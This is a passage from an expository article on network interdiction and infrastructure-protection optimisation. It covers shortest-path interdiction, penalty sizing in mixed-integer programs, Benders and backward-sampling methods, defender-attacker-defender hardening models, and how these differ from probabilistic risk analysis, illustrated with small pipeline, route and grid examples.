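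The two players again pull in opposite directions, and the dual of the traveller's problem again removes the conflict. Give each node $i$ a label $\pi_i$, with 0 at the origin $s$, and require that the label rise along an arc by no more than the time it takes to cross that arc. If you add up these limits along any route, the destination's label can't exceed the length of that route, so it can't exceed the length of the shortest one. It can equal it, though, because each node's true distance from the origin is an allowed label. The largest possible label at the destination $t$ is therefore the traveller's shortest time. Both players' problems are now maximisations, so they merge:

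$$\max_{x,\pi}\;\pi_t \quad\text{with}\quad \pi_j-\pi_i\le c_k+d_kx_k\ \text{ for each arc } k \text{ from } i \text{ to } j,\qquad \sum_k r_kx_k\le R.$$

This is a mixed-integer program because the attack variables must be whole numbers, while the labels can take fractional values. In the route example, the limits are $\pi_t\le 10+4x_1$, $\pi_t\le 12+4x_2$ and $\pi_t\le 15+4x_3$, and the interdictor can set only one $x$ to 1. The best choice is $x_1=1$, which gives $\pi_t=12$.

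### Delay by the hour or by the checkpoint

Fulkerson and Harding studied an easier version in *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint* (1977), where the interdictor can add any amount of delay within a budget and divide it among arcs. Suppose the interdictor in the route example has 4 hours of delay to add. Adding 3 to Route 1 and 1 to Route 2 makes both take 13 hours, so the fastest trip is an hour longer than the checkpoint can make it.

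No other division of the delay does better. Routes 1 and 2 take 22 hours in total, so with 4 hours of delay they take at most 26, and at least one of them takes no more than 13. The 22 is the smallest total travel time for sending two units through the network when each road can carry one. In general, the best such bound comes from a minimum-cost flow problem in which each arc's capacity is the amount of budget needed to add an hour to it. Computers solve these problems quickly even on large networks.

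Israeli and Wood's *Shortest-path network interdiction* (2002) makes attacking each arc a yes-or-no decision, and an attack either adds a fixed delay to the arc or destroys it. This version is NP-hard, as Khachiyan and colleagues showed in 2008. It also changes the best plan, because an interdictor with a single checkpoint should leave Route 2 alone, whereas one who can divide the delay should put a quarter of it there. Patrol hours are probably close to the divisible case, and demolished bridges to the yes-or-no case.

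Optimisation software usually begins a yes-or-no problem by solving its relaxation, which allows fractions of an attack. In the route example, the best plan in the relaxation puts three quarters of a checkpoint on Route 1 and a quarter on Route 2, and the answer is again 13. Because the relaxation also allows whole attacks, 13 is an upper bound on the true answer, which is 12. The software then searches for the best whole-number plan, and it can skip more of the search when the bound is closer to the true answer.

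### From risk to length

A smuggler may not mind a slow route if it is a safe one. Let $p_k$ be the chance of crossing arc $k$ undetected. If detection on one arc is independent of detection on the others, the chance of getting through is the product of the $p_k$ along the route. Shortest-path methods add, but a logarithm turns a product into a sum:

$$-\ln\Big(\prod_k p_k\Big)=\sum_k(-\ln p_k).$$

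If each arc $k$ has length $-\ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the smuggler's chance of getting through it, the shortest route is the one with the best chance of success. A route past two guard posts with chances of 0.9 and 0.8 has length 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.328 and a 0.72 chance of success. This is shorter and safer than a route past a single post with a chance of 0.70, which has length 0.357.

A detector that lowers the chance of crossing an arc undetected from $p_k$ to $q_k$ adds a delay of $\ln(p_k/q_k)$. Halving the chance therefore adds about 0.69, regardless of its original value. The police can then place detectors with the same program that places checkpoints, with Wollmer's infiltrator looking for the shortest path. A detector that never misses would add an infinite delay, which is equivalent to destroying the arc.

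The step assumes that the chances of passing each post are independent. If one set of forged papers fools every post, a smuggler who has passed the first is more likely to pass the second, and the product understates the chance of getting through. The step also works for only one smuggler at a time. Suppose the police expect either of two smugglers, with equal probability. One plan leaves them chances of 0.9 and 0.1 of getting through, and another leaves them 0.5 each. The lengths add up to about 2.41 under the first plan and 1.39 under the second, so a program that maximised total length would choose the first, even though the average chance is 0.5 under both.

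### Attacks on capacity and attacks on cost

Many operators do more than choose a route. Brown and colleagues, whose examples range from oil reserves to border patrols at Yuma, Arizona, give a general attacker-defender model:

$$\max_{x\in X}\;\min_{y\in Y(x)}\;cy.$$

Here $y$ lists everything the operator does, such as how much to pump or generate and where to send it, and $c$ gives the cost of each activity, so $cy$ is the total cost. $X$ and $Y(x)$ are again the attacks within the attacker's means and the operator's remaining options. If the operator's problem is a linear program, it has the form

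$$\min_{y\ge 0}\;cy\quad\text{with}\quad Ay=b,\qquad Fy\le U(1-x).$$

The equations $Ay=b$ keep the system in balance, for example by making the oil entering a pumping station equal the oil leaving it. The operator's use of each component is $Fy$, and under the last limit a component loses all its capacity when the attacker strikes it. The model must have a solution after every possible attack, so Brown and colleagues let the operator leave demand unmet at a penalty. They note that the electricity industry already uses linear models of this kind to study the security of power grids.

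The attack in this form is a "capacity attack". As in the maximum-flow model, the dual would then contain a product of two unknowns, because limits turn into costs in a dual and costs turn into limits. Brown and colleagues avoid the product with the same remedy, a change to a "cost attack", in which the operator pays a penalty $p_k$ for each unit of a struck component's capacity that it uses:

$$\max_{x\in X}\;\min_{y\ge 0}\;\Big(cy+\sum_k p_kx_k(Fy)_k\Big)\quad\text{with}\quad Ay=b,\qquad Fy\le u.$$

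Now $x$ appears among the costs, so in the dual it appears in the constraint limits, where it isn't multiplied by another variable, and the merged problem is linear. The maximum-flow model used this method with a penalty of 1, which is enough because a unit of capacity there can add at most one unit of delivered oil. Attacks that delay traffic in a road network don't need this change, because delay is already a cost. When an attack removes only part of an arc's capacity, Zhou and colleagues replace the arc with two parallel ones. The first has the capacity that the attack would remove and carries the penalty, and the second has the rest.

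#### How large the penalty should be

The penalty must be large enough that the operator never gains by using a struck component. In the pipeline example, suppose that sending a unit of oil through any pipeline costs 1 and leaving a unit of demand unmet costs 20. Delivering a unit takes two pipelines, so it costs 2 and avoids a cost of 20, which makes a unit of capacity worth at most 18 to the operator. If the penalty were 10, the operator would send oil through a destroyed pipeline for a total of 12 rather than leave demand unmet, and the model would understate the damage. A penalty of 20 would raise that total to 22, so the operator would leave the demand unmet.

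The simple choice is a penalty of 20, equal to the cost of unmet demand. Brown and colleagues set the penalty this way for their crude-oil network. They add that the modeller can subtract the lowest possible shipping cost, which here reduces the penalty to just over 18. Exactly 18 would also work for choosing the attack and would give the right total cost, although the operator would be indifferent between using the destroyed pipeline and leaving demand unmet.

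This effort is worthwhile because a larger penalty weakens the bound from the relaxation. Suppose that an attack in the route example destroys a road instead of delaying it, and that the interdictor can make one attack. The best attack is still on Route 1, and the traveller still needs 12 hours. The number of nodes times the length of the longest arc is always a safe penalty, since no sensible detour can be longer. In the route example, this penalty is 2 × 15 = 30 hours. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (Croella, Furini and colleagues, 2026) traces this choice of penalty to Israeli and Wood.

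With that penalty, the relaxation spreads the one attack over all three roads and brings each to 22⅓ hours, nearly double the true answer of 12. A penalty of 2 hours is enough to make Route 1 no quicker than Route 2, and with that penalty the relaxation gives exactly 12 hours.

### Proposals and replies

Large models can have too many routes or operating plans to handle all at once. Benders decomposition, which Jacques Benders published in 1962, adds them as needed. The computer alternates between solving a master problem to choose an attack and solving the operator's problem to find the best reply. Each reply adds a limit to the master problem, because the operator could use the same reply against any other attack, with a result that is easy to calculate.

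Here is the whole exchange for the route example with its 4-hour checkpoint:

| Round | Proposed checkpoint | Upper bound on the trip | Traveller's reply | Actual trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | Route 1 | 10 |
| 2 | Route 1 | 14 | Route 2 | 12 |
| 3 | Route 1 | 12 | Route 2 | 12 |

The first reply shows that the trip can't take longer than $10+4x_1$. Under that limit, the best proposal is a checkpoint on Route 1, which would give 14 if the traveller had no other road. The second reply adds the limit $12+4x_2$. Under both limits, no proposal can give more than 12, and the checkpoint on Route 1 achieves 12, so it is optimal. This is established without considering Route 3. On a large network, leaving out such routes can save a great deal of computation, since most routes are too roundabout for anyone to use after any attack.

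The same exchange works for the general model, because once the attack is fixed, the operator's problem is an ordinary linear program. But the penalties also appear in the limits. If an attack destroys a road and the penalty is 30 hours, the first reply limits the trip only to $10+30x_1$ hours, so the master problem starts with an upper bound of 40 hours.

### Constraints that discard good attacks

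Israeli and Wood improved the exchange with constraints they called supervalid inequalities. Unlike an ordinary valid inequality, which every allowed plan satisfies, a supervalid inequality may rule out allowed plans, including optimal ones, as long as at least one optimal plan remains or the computer has already found one.

The simplest kind comes from the traveller's replies and needs no penalty. If Route 1 takes 10 hours and Route 2 takes 12, any attack that forces a trip of more than 12 hours must hit both routes. One checkpoint can't do that, so 12 hours is the longest trip the attacker can force.

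The delays can make such constraints stronger. Suppose a route takes 10 hours and has several places for a checkpoint, each adding 4 hours, and the best plan found so far forces a trip of 15 hours. A single checkpoint would lengthen this route to only 14 hours, so any better plan needs at least two on it.

In *Shortest-path network interdiction*, Israeli and Wood developed two decomposition methods. One adds supervalid inequalities to Benders decomposition. The other uses a covering problem as its master problem, with only the budget and the requirement to hit every route found so far as constraints. Both methods were orders of magnitude faster than solving the mixed-integer program directly, though supervalid inequalities sped up the direct solution too. For attacks that destroy arcs, they recommended the covering method because it avoids penalties.

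### Tighter penalties

Croella and colleagues returned to the direct approach and asked how small the penalties can be. Their interdictor destroys arcs to maximize the total shortest distance of trips between chosen origins and destinations. They assume that no attack within the interdictor's budget makes any of these trips impossible.

Every arc has a smallest safe penalty for each origin, and using all of these smallest values together is also safe. An attack may hit several arcs, and a route may use more than one of them, but the proof shows that it is enough to look at routes that use a single destroyed arc. The smallest safe penalty is then the largest amount by which such a route could improve on the best route still open.

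The size of the penalty depends on the attack budget. In the route example, if the interdictor can destroy one road, Route 1 needs a penalty of 2 and the other routes need none. With two attacks, the interdictor can destroy Routes 1 and 2 and force the traveller onto Route 3, so Route 1 needs a penalty of 5 and Route 2 needs a penalty of 3.

Calculating the smallest penalties means trying every attack, which would solve the whole problem. Croella and colleagues therefore calculate slightly larger ones quickly. Suppose the interdictor has three strikes and uses one on an arc. Their method finds three detours around that arc such that no single strike can block two of them. The other two strikes can't block all three, so the traveller never needs a detour longer than the longest of the three. The length of that detour minus the length of the arc is a safe penalty. A refinement takes account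 of where the trip began and often shows that an arc needs no penalty.

The penalties were tested on 229 problems covering trips between all pairs of nodes. The networks had up to 100 nodes and 1,412 arcs, and each problem had a 30-minute time limit.

| | Uniform penalty | Best new penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 229 | 52 | 190 |
| Average excess of the relaxation's bound, on 196 problems | 102.5% | 4.6% |
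| Average penalty, relative to the uniform one | 100% | 0.8% |

On a subset of 124 of these problems, the covering method solved only 13, while the direct approach with the new penalties solved 116. An attack can lengthen the total by hitting any arc on any of the chosen trips, and with many trips those arcs include most of the network. Each covering constraint therefore rules out very little.

With one trip, the ranking is reversed. An attack forces a trip of at least a given length exactly when it hits every shorter route, so the covering problem loses no relevant information. Croella and colleagues generated new grids from Israeli and Wood's description because the originals were not available. The covering method was fastest for every grid size and budget. On grids of 12 by 12 nodes with ten strikes, it took about 7 seconds on average, while the direct approach took 373 seconds with the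 new penalties and 62 when supervalid inequalities were added. So the 2002 advice still holds for a single traveller, which is the usual case in smuggling models.

On one of the new grids, a penalty of 10 was too small and led to an attack that wasn't the best. Israeli and Wood had used 10, the length of the longest arc, as one of their uniform delays.

### When delays reinforce each other

The gain from a checkpoint depends on where the others are. In the route example, a checkpoint on Route 2 alone gains nothing. If Route 1 already has one, adding a checkpoint on Route 2 gains 2 hours, because the traveller goes back to Route 1, which takes 14 hours with its checkpoint. Checkpoints along the same road instead reduce each other's gain. If Route 1 had two legs that could each have a checkpoint, either checkpoint would push the traveller onto Route 2, and the other would then add nothing.

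For delays, Zhou and colleagues give a condition for each of these two patterns, based on the loops in the network when the direction of travel on arcs is ignored. If every pair of attackable arcs that share a loop point in opposite directions around it, the gain from a delay never shrinks as the interdictor adds others. If every such pair point in the same direction, the gain never grows. Each condition is also necessary for its pattern to hold for all road lengths and for every origin and destination. The route example satisfies the first condition, but it would satisfy neither if Route 1 had two attackable legs and Route 2 were also attackable.

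Attacks on a network can still reinforce each other for particular arc lengths. In a five-node example from Croella and colleagues, destroying one arc adds 19 to the total of all shortest distances and destroying another adds 14. Destroying both adds 39, which is 6 more than the sum of the separate increases.

Zhou and colleagues tested the constraints they build from these patterns on road networks, the largest of which, that of Austin, Texas, has 7,388 nodes. Their attacker changed supplies and demands at the nodes, a kind of attack whose effects may reinforce but never weaken each other, and their operator could pay for repairs. Their method found the best attack in under 300 seconds, while MibS, a general solver for bilevel programs, was already reaching its one-hour limit at 1,603 nodes. They ran no tests on shortest paths, so it is unknown how much time their loop conditions would save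 there.

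## Which parts of a network should be protected?

Hardening part of a network changes which attack does the most damage. In the pipeline example, suppose the owner can harden one pipeline and the attacker can see which one. If the attacker has one strike, the owner should harden A1. The attacker then strikes B1 or B2, and 5 units a day reach the city instead of 4. If the attacker has two strikes, hardening A1 achieves nothing, because the attacker can still destroy B1 and B2 and stop the flow. The owner should harden B1 or B2 instead. The most damaging attack is then on A1 and either A2 or A3, and 2 units a day get through.

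| Pipelines hardened | Best choice against one strike | Best choice against two strikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | leaves 4 | leaves 0 |
| One | A1, leaves 5 | B1 or B2, leaves 2 |
| Two | A1 and any other, leaves 5 | A1 and either B1 or B2, leaves 5 |
| Three | A1, B1 and B2, leaves 8 | A1, B1 and B2, leaves 6 |

Hardening A1 rules out the worst single strike but saves only 1 unit, because the next-worst strike is almost as damaging. *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2015) makes the same point about infrastructure in general, that protecting against the worst attack may be enough if it is far worse than all the others, but hardly helps if many attacks are about equally bad.

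If the owner can harden two pipelines, hardening A1 and B1 creates a protected route that carries 5 units to the city however many of the other pipelines the attacker destroys. Hardening B1 and B2, the two targets of the worst attack, would leave only 2 units, because the attacker would then attack A1 and A2.

### When two stages are enough

In a defender-attacker model, the defender places protection and the attacker then replies. Brown and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary city that has more subway stations than it can guard. An attack on unguarded station $k$ causes a loss of $c_k$, and an attack on a guarded station causes none. Let $w_k$ be 1 if the city guards the station and $x_k$ be 1 if the attackers go there. With $m$ teams of guards and $b$ teams of attackers, the problem is

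$$\min_{w}\;\max_{x}\;\sum_k c_k(1-w_k)\,x_k \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_k w_k=m,\qquad \sum_k x_k=b.$$

Because the losses add up, the city can rank its stations by value and guard the top $m$. Suppose four stations are worth 9, 7, 4 and 2, two teams attack, and the city has one team of guards. The guards should go to the station worth 9, which leaves a loss of 7 + 4 = 11. Guarding the station worth 7 would leave a loss of 9 + 4 = 13.

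Software can solve much more complicated models of this kind if the attacker's problem is a linear program that has whole-number solutions even when the model doesn't require them. The modeller can then replace the attacker's maximisation with its dual, which is a minimisation, and combine it with the defender's minimisation into a single problem. Placing detectors to catch a smuggler is one example, because the smuggler's problem is to find a shortest path. Without this property, the modeller needs slower, specialised methods.

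The subway model doesn't fit pipelines, because the damage from losing one pipeline depends on which others are lost, so there is no fixed value to use as $c_k$. Brown and colleagues point out that a two-stage model of defence can't represent in detail how the operator runs the system. They suggest using such a model only when a single component's contribution is easy to define.

### Adding the operator's reply

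An owner who wants to allow for rerouting needs a defender-attacker-defender model, in which the owner hardens, the attacker strikes, and the operator makes the best of what is left:

$$\min_{w\in W}\;\max_{x\in X(w)}\;\min_{y\in Y(x)}\;cy.$$

The list $w$ records which components the owner hardens, and $W$ contains every plan the defence budget allows. $X(w)$ contains the attacks the attacker can still make, and the rest is the same as in the attacker-defender model. In the pipeline example, $cy$ can be the number of units the city goes without. The owner and the operator both want this number to be low, so both minimise it.

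The penalties from the previous section make hardening easy to represent. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014), in *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems*, give each component an ordinary version and a hardened version. The owner's spending determines which version is available, and after an attack the operator incurs a penalty for using the ordinary version but not the hardened one. The same approach covers new construction, because a planned pipeline is a component with no capacity until the owner pays for it. The model can also group components that one attack would disable together, such as the pumps and tanks on a single site or machines that share a power supply.

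The extra stage makes the problem much harder to solve. As before, taking the dual of the operator's problem lets it be merged with the attacker's, but this leaves a maximisation inside the owner's minimisation. Taking a second dual doesn't help, because the attacker's choices are whole numbers, and problems with whole-number choices don't in general have a dual linear program with the same optimal value. In 2006, Brown and colleagues expected that converting the three stages into a single program would usually be impossible. In 2014, Alderson and colleagues knew of no standard software for three-stage problems.

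Trying every combination of defence and attack works for small networks. If a city has seven bridges and wants to protect three of them against an attack on any two, its planners need to run their traffic model only 35 × 21 = 735 times. But there are about 8.4 billion ways to choose eight components to protect out of 69, and planners would have to find the worst attack against each choice.

### Proposing a defence and attacking it

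The usual solution is an exchange of proposals and replies, like the one that found the best checkpoint in the route example. The owner now makes the proposals. The algorithm described by Alderson and colleagues keeps a list of attacks and repeats two steps:

1. Find the defence that would work best if the attacks on the list were the only ones possible.
2. Find the worst attack on that defence and add it to the list.

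With $K$ attacks on the list, the problem in step 1 is

$$\min_{w,\,y^1,\dots,y^K,\,z}\;z \quad\text{with}\quad z\ge f(w,x^k,y^k)\ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,K.$$

Here $x^k$ is an attack on the list, $y^k$ is the operator's response to it, and $f$ is the resulting cost. Because the attacks are now fixed data, the problem no longer includes a maximisation. If the operator's problem is linear, the full problem is an integer program that ordinary software can solve.

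The answer to step 1 is optimistic, because a real attacker can also choose attacks that aren't on the list. Step 2 gives the true damage that the proposed defence allows. Once the two figures meet, the defence is optimal. Here is the whole exchange for the pipeline example with two hardenings and two strikes:

| Round | Proposed hardening | Most the city could receive, judging by the list | Worst attack on the proposal | What the city receives |
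|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10 | B1 and B2 | 0 |
| 2 | B1 and B2 | 10 | A1 and A2 | 2 |
| 3 | A1 and B1 | 5 | A2 and B2 | 5 |

By round 3, the list contains the attack on B1 and B2 and the attack on A1 and A2. Hardening A1 and B1 leaves 5 units after the first attack and 8 after the second, and no other pair has a better worst case. The worst possible attack on this defence also leaves 5 units, so the search ends after examining three attacks.

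In Brown and colleagues' 2006 version, each listed attack adds a constraint that estimates how much the owner could save by hardening its targets, rather than working out a new reply to the attack. For example, the attack on B1 and B2 limits the flow to $5w_{B1}+5w_{B2}$, which is exactly right. Other constraints allow too much flow. An attack on A2 and B1 leaves 5 units. If the owner hardens B1, the constraint allows 10, but the loss of A2 would limit the flow to 8. Alderson and colleagues avoid this error by working out a separate reply to each attack, but every new attack then makes the program larger.

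Step 2 must find the worst attack, or one close to it, because a weak attack makes a poor defence look safe. Random trials are a bad way to find such an attack. Alderson and colleagues drew 10,000 random attacks on Harris and Ross's railway network for each number of strikes from one to seven. With several strikes, even the most damaging random attack did far less damage than the worst possible attack.

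### Protecting facilities

The operator's reply is sometimes simple enough to avoid a separate third stage. *A bilevel mixed-integer program for critical infrastructure protection planning* (Scaparra and Church, 2008) models a service with several facilities, such as depots or clinics. The owner can harden a few facilities in advance to keep the total distance between customers and facilities as short as possible. An attacker then closes a certain number of facilities, and each customer uses the nearest one still open. Because the customers follow a fixed rule, Scaparra and Church write it into the attacker's problem, which leaves two stages.

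Facilities depend on one another, as pipelines do. Suppose three depots stand along a road at 0, 1 and 10 kilometres, each with one customer next door. If the attacker can close one depot, the owner should harden the one at 10 kilometres, because its customer would otherwise travel 9 kilometres. If the attacker can close two, the owner should harden the depot at 1 kilometre, so that the customers at the ends of the road travel 1 + 9 = 10 kilometres in total. Hardening the depot at 10 kilometres instead would let the attacker close the other two, and their customers would travel 10 + 9 = 19 kilometres.

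According to *A Backward Sampling Framework for Interdiction Problems with Fortification* (Lozano and Smith, 2017), Church and Scaparra first solved the problem in 2007 by listing every possible attack in a single program, which is practical only if there aren't too many attacks. Their 2008 paper uses implicit enumeration, which rules out large groups of defences without examining each one. To improve on a given defence, a new one must protect at least one target of the worst attack on the old one, because otherwise the attacker could repeat that attack.

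In the pipeline example with two strikes, the worst attack on the undefended network hits B1 and B2, so any useful plan must harden one of them. If the owner hardens B1, the worst attack hits A1 and A2, so the other hardening must go to A1 or A2. The same reasoning applies if the owner starts with B2. The search therefore considers only four of the ten possible pairs. With four strikes and eight hardenings, it would consider at most $4^8=65{,}536$ complete plans, out of 8.4 billion possible plans for a network of 69 components. It must still find a worst attack at each step, so its speed depends on how quickly it can do that.

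### Backward sampling

Lozano and Smith's method speeds up each search for the worst attack. It starts with a sample of the operator's possible plans, such as a hundred good routes through a road network, and finds the attack that would do the most damage if the operator had to choose from the sample. This can overstate the damage, because the operator may have a better plan outside the sample. The computer then calculates the true damage by solving the operator's full problem for that attack. If the two figures are equal, no other attack is worse. Otherwise, the computer adds the operator's best response to the sample and repeats the search.

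If all the sampled routes share a few roads, the attacker can block the whole sample by hitting those roads, and the estimate of the damage is far too high. To avoid this, Lozano and Smith limit how many sampled routes may use the same road. A larger sample gives a better estimate but makes the attacker's problem harder to solve.

The method for finding the worst attack is equivalent to Benders decomposition when attacks only add costs and the operator's problem is a linear program. The method's advantage is that it never uses a dual, so the operator's problem can take any form. Lozano and Smith also apply it to a factory that must decide when to set up production and how much to make. The "attacks" are periods of lost capacity, which machine failures may cause, and the owner protects some periods with preventive maintenance.

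One method chooses a defence using covering constraints. The computer keeps track of the best defence found so far and the most damage an attack could still do against it. Whenever it finds an attack that does at least that much damage, it adds a constraint that any better defence must protect at least one of that attack's targets. The search ends when no defence within the budget satisfies all the constraints.

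These rules give a short proof that two hardenings can leave at most 5 units after two strikes in the pipeline example. Hardening A1 and B1 leaves 5. A strike on A1 alone leaves 4, and a strike on B1 or B2 alone leaves 5, so the owner would have to harden all three to leave more than 5.

Lozano and Smith tested their program on shortest-path problems in which the owner can harden roads against delays. They compared it with a 2011 program by Cappanera and Scaparra that solves the same problem by implicit enumeration. Each row of the table covers 60 problems, with a four-hour limit on each.

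| Grid size | Hardenings | Attacks | Backward sampling, average seconds | Implicit enumeration, average seconds | Solved by implicit enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 60 |
| 20 × 20 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 26.7 | 60 |
| 20 × 20 | 4 | 5 | 5.8 | 2,495.2 | 56 |
| 30 × 30 | 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 766.9 | 60 |
| 30 × 30 | 4 | 5 | 18.6 | 4,256.8 | 26 |

Backward sampling solved every problem. On the easiest problems, it was roughly twenty to forty-five times faster than implicit enumeration, less than the consistent speedup of more than a hundredfold that Lozano and Smith describe. The table understates the speedup on the hardest problems because its averages for implicit enumeration leave out the problems that method failed to solve.

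They also tested the program on three real road maps, the largest of which has 330,386 nodes and about 1.2 million arcs. It found the best defence within the time limit in 155 of 162 cases. On the largest map, the cases it solved took about two hours on average.

Extra attacks slowed the program much more than extra hardenings did. On ten 30 × 30 grids with four hardenings, the average time rose from 7 seconds with four attacks to about 20 minutes with eight, and with ten attacks the program solved only two of the ten problems. Raising the number of hardenings from 4 to 20, with four attacks, increased the average only from 7 to 37 seconds. Finding attacks takes nearly all the computing time. In one problem, choosing defences took 5 seconds out of about three hours.

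Lozano and Smith save some of this time by putting aside any defence that looks unlikely to improve much on the best one found so far, and returning to it at the end. With one setting, this cut the solution time for the three-hour problem to 66 minutes, but a different setting made the program slower on another hard problem.

### Protecting the targets of the worst attack

A planner without a three-stage model may find the worst attack, harden all its targets, and use any remaining hardenings on the next-best options. In the pipeline example with two hardenings and two strikes, this approach hardens B1 and B2 and saves only 2 of the 5 units that the best defence would save.

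Brown and colleagues measured the cost of the rule on a standard test grid published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). This imaginary grid has two areas, with 48 connection points called buses, 69 power lines and 66 generating units. The attacker can make four attacks on lines, and the owner can protect eight lines. When two lines share towers, an attack on one also destroys the other. Each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs $1,000.

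| Defence | Cost of the worst attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| none | $915,023 |
| best eight lines | $421,028 |
| all four original targets, then the best four others | $538,192 |

Protecting all four original targets makes the worst attack almost 28% more costly than it is under the best defence. The best defence protects only two of the four. The attacker then ignores the other two because striking them is no longer worthwhile, so the owner can use the other six protections elsewhere. Brown and colleagues add that a real planner who protected all four targets would probably do even worse, because their program chose the other four protected lines optimally.

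In 2005, Brown and colleagues used a version of the same rule on an unnamed section of the US grid with about 5,000 lines and 500 substations, because the three-stage model was too hard to solve at that size. They assumed that there were ten attackers, that it would take one to destroy a line and three to destroy a substation, and that repairs would take two days for a line and 15 days for a substation.

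The worst attack that Brown and colleagues' program found hit three substations and a line. Over 15 days, it left 356 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of demand unserved. This was little more than 2% of total demand, but at the peak it was equivalent to cutting off nearly three million homes. After those three substations were hardened, another attack, on three other substations and a line, left less than 160 GWh unserved. Brown and colleagues then hardened those three substations as well, plus one more that had seemed important in a run with 15 attackers. With seven of the roughly 500 substations hardened, the loss fell to 90 GWh, three quarters less than in the first attack.

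The best set of seven substations might reduce it further, since the rule doesn't search for the best combination. The difference may be small here, however, because the rule's early mistakes can matter less as the budget grows. In the pipeline example, a second round of the rule hardens A1 and A2. The four hardened pipelines then leave 8 units after any attack, which is the best possible result with four hardenings.

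The figure of 90 GWh could also be too low. The attacks the program finds may be only nearly optimal, so a perfect attacker might do slightly more damage. The model also assumes that the operator can rearrange generation in an orderly way after the attack, and it leaves out cascading failures, in which one overloaded component brings down others. *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks* (Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang, 2025) found that earlier reviews of attack and defence had given cascading failures limited attention and that testing the models against real data remained a challenge.

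### Why a ranked list can fail

Military planners usually draw up a ranked list of assets to defend. US Army manuals from the early 2000s rank assets by how essential and how exposed they are, how hard they would be to restore, and how likely an attack is. Decision-makers then set the budget and protect assets from the top of the list down.

Brown and colleagues object that a ranked list can only add one asset at a time, although the best pair may not include the best single asset. For example, a town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre, but with two it would choose two other places so that one truck was always reasonably close. The five pipelines can't be ranked for hardening either, because the best one to harden depends on the attacker's budget.

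Simple measures of a component's importance have the same weakness. Alderson and colleagues warn against using replacement cost, historical importance or the number of connections. Even in a maximum-flow problem, the most important component is not necessarily the one with the largest capacity or the most flow.

A ranked list of components to protect does work for some systems. In their 2014 tutorial, Alderson and colleagues report on a real but anonymous power system. As the attacker's budget grew, the worst attack dropped several of its earlier targets as well as adding new ones. But against an attacker with a budget of ten, each larger optimal defence contained all the smaller ones, so a ranked list would have been right. With no defence, the worst attack hit three substations. Once the owner had hardened one of these, the attacker left the other two alone and hit four different substations,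 and the best second hardening was to protect one of those four. Alderson and colleagues attribute the nested defences to equal hardening costs and to the absence of other small groups of especially critical components.

They also use resilience curves, which show how a system's performance falls as the number of attacks rises. On Harris and Ross's railway network, four attacks cut capacity from 163,000 tons a day to about 50,000 if nothing is hardened. Hardening six sections of track raises the remaining capacity to just over 80,000. Seven attacks stop all traffic if nothing is hardened, and ten are needed if two sections are. With six sections hardened, about a fifth of the original capacity survives any ten attacks.

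For their 2015 paper, Alderson and colleagues invented a fuel network with two supply points and 14 places that each need one barrel. Moving a barrel along a link costs $1, and each barrel that doesn't arrive costs $10. The undamaged network costs $25 to run. The table shows what it costs after the worst attack if the owner has chosen the best links to harden.

| Links attacked | No hardening | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
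|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 | $32 | $30 | $29 | $27 | $27 |
| 2 | $62 | $50 | $47 | $47 | $42 | $40 |
| 3 | $87 | $80 | $67 | $64 | $49 | $43 |
| 4 | $113 | $82 | $74 | $71 | $63 | $55 |
| 5 | $131 | $104 | $96 | $80 | $65 | $59 |

When a network faces three attacks, the best links to harden follow a simple order of priority. But no single order works for every number of attacks, so an owner who doesn't know how many to expect can't rely on a fixed order.

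The table also shows that the benefit of each additional hardening doesn't shrink steadily. Against three attacks, successive hardenings save $7, $13, $3, $15 and $6, so an owner who stopped after the third would miss the largest saving. Similarly, in the pipeline example with one strike, a second hardening gains nothing but a third gains 3 units.

Alderson and colleagues then let the owner build new links, each invulnerable and twice as expensive as hardening an old one. With enough money for four hardenings, the best plan depends on how many attacks the owner expects:

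- Two attacks: build two links.
- Three attacks: build one link and harden two.
- Four attacks: build a different link and harden a different pair.
- Five attacks: harden four links and build none.

New links help partly because they shorten deliveries even when nobody attacks. Moving spare capacity is another option, and Brown and colleagues found that it could make some supply chains much less vulnerable at almost no cost.

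An owner may still need a fixed list, since construction takes years and money arrives in stages. The model can produce one if each choice is held fixed when solving for the next. Solving it again without that restriction shows how much protection is lost by following the list. The same comparison can show the loss when politics dictates part of the defence, for example if a city insists on protecting a landmark bridge.

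The owner of the fuel network has to choose one plan without knowing how many links an attacker will hit. Alderson and colleagues compare three plans that each cost as much as hardening two links. One plan hardens two of the most important links, and the other two each build a different new link. All three improve on the original network, but none is best for every number of attacks. They recommend building one of the new links because it gives the lowest cost against one, three, four or five attacks and is a close second against two.

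## Should attacks be treated as choices or as chance events?

The hardening models let the attacker look at the defences and then pick the most damaging targets left. Many risk analysts work differently. In probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers developed to study accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors, the analyst lists what could go wrong and estimates how likely and how harmful each event would be. For terrorism, the usual version multiplies three numbers for each target:

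$$\text{risk}=\Pr(\text{attack})\times\Pr(\text{success, given an attack})\times\text{consequence}.$$

Analysts call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. The attacker's choice enters this calculation as a number, usually based on expert judgement, whereas an interdiction model calculates the choice.

In the pipeline example, the two approaches lead to different defences. Suppose the owner can harden one pipeline and expects to lose two. If the losses are accidents, each of the ten possible pairs may be equally likely, and an accident to a hardened pipeline does no harm.

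| Pipeline hardened | Average flow after two random failures | Flow after the worst two strikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 0 |
| A1 | 5.2 | 0 |
| A2 or A3 | 4.2 | 0 |
| B1 or B2 | 4.9 | 2 |

The owner should harden A1 to protect against accidents, but B1 or B2 to protect against an attacker. With A1 hardened, B1 and B2 are the only pair whose loss stops the flow. That pair is lost by chance one time in ten, but an attacker who understands the network picks it every time.

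A risk analyst might give the attack on B1 and B2 a probability close to 1. That leads to the right choice here, but the estimate goes out of date once the owner hardens B1, because the attacker will then switch to A1 and A2.

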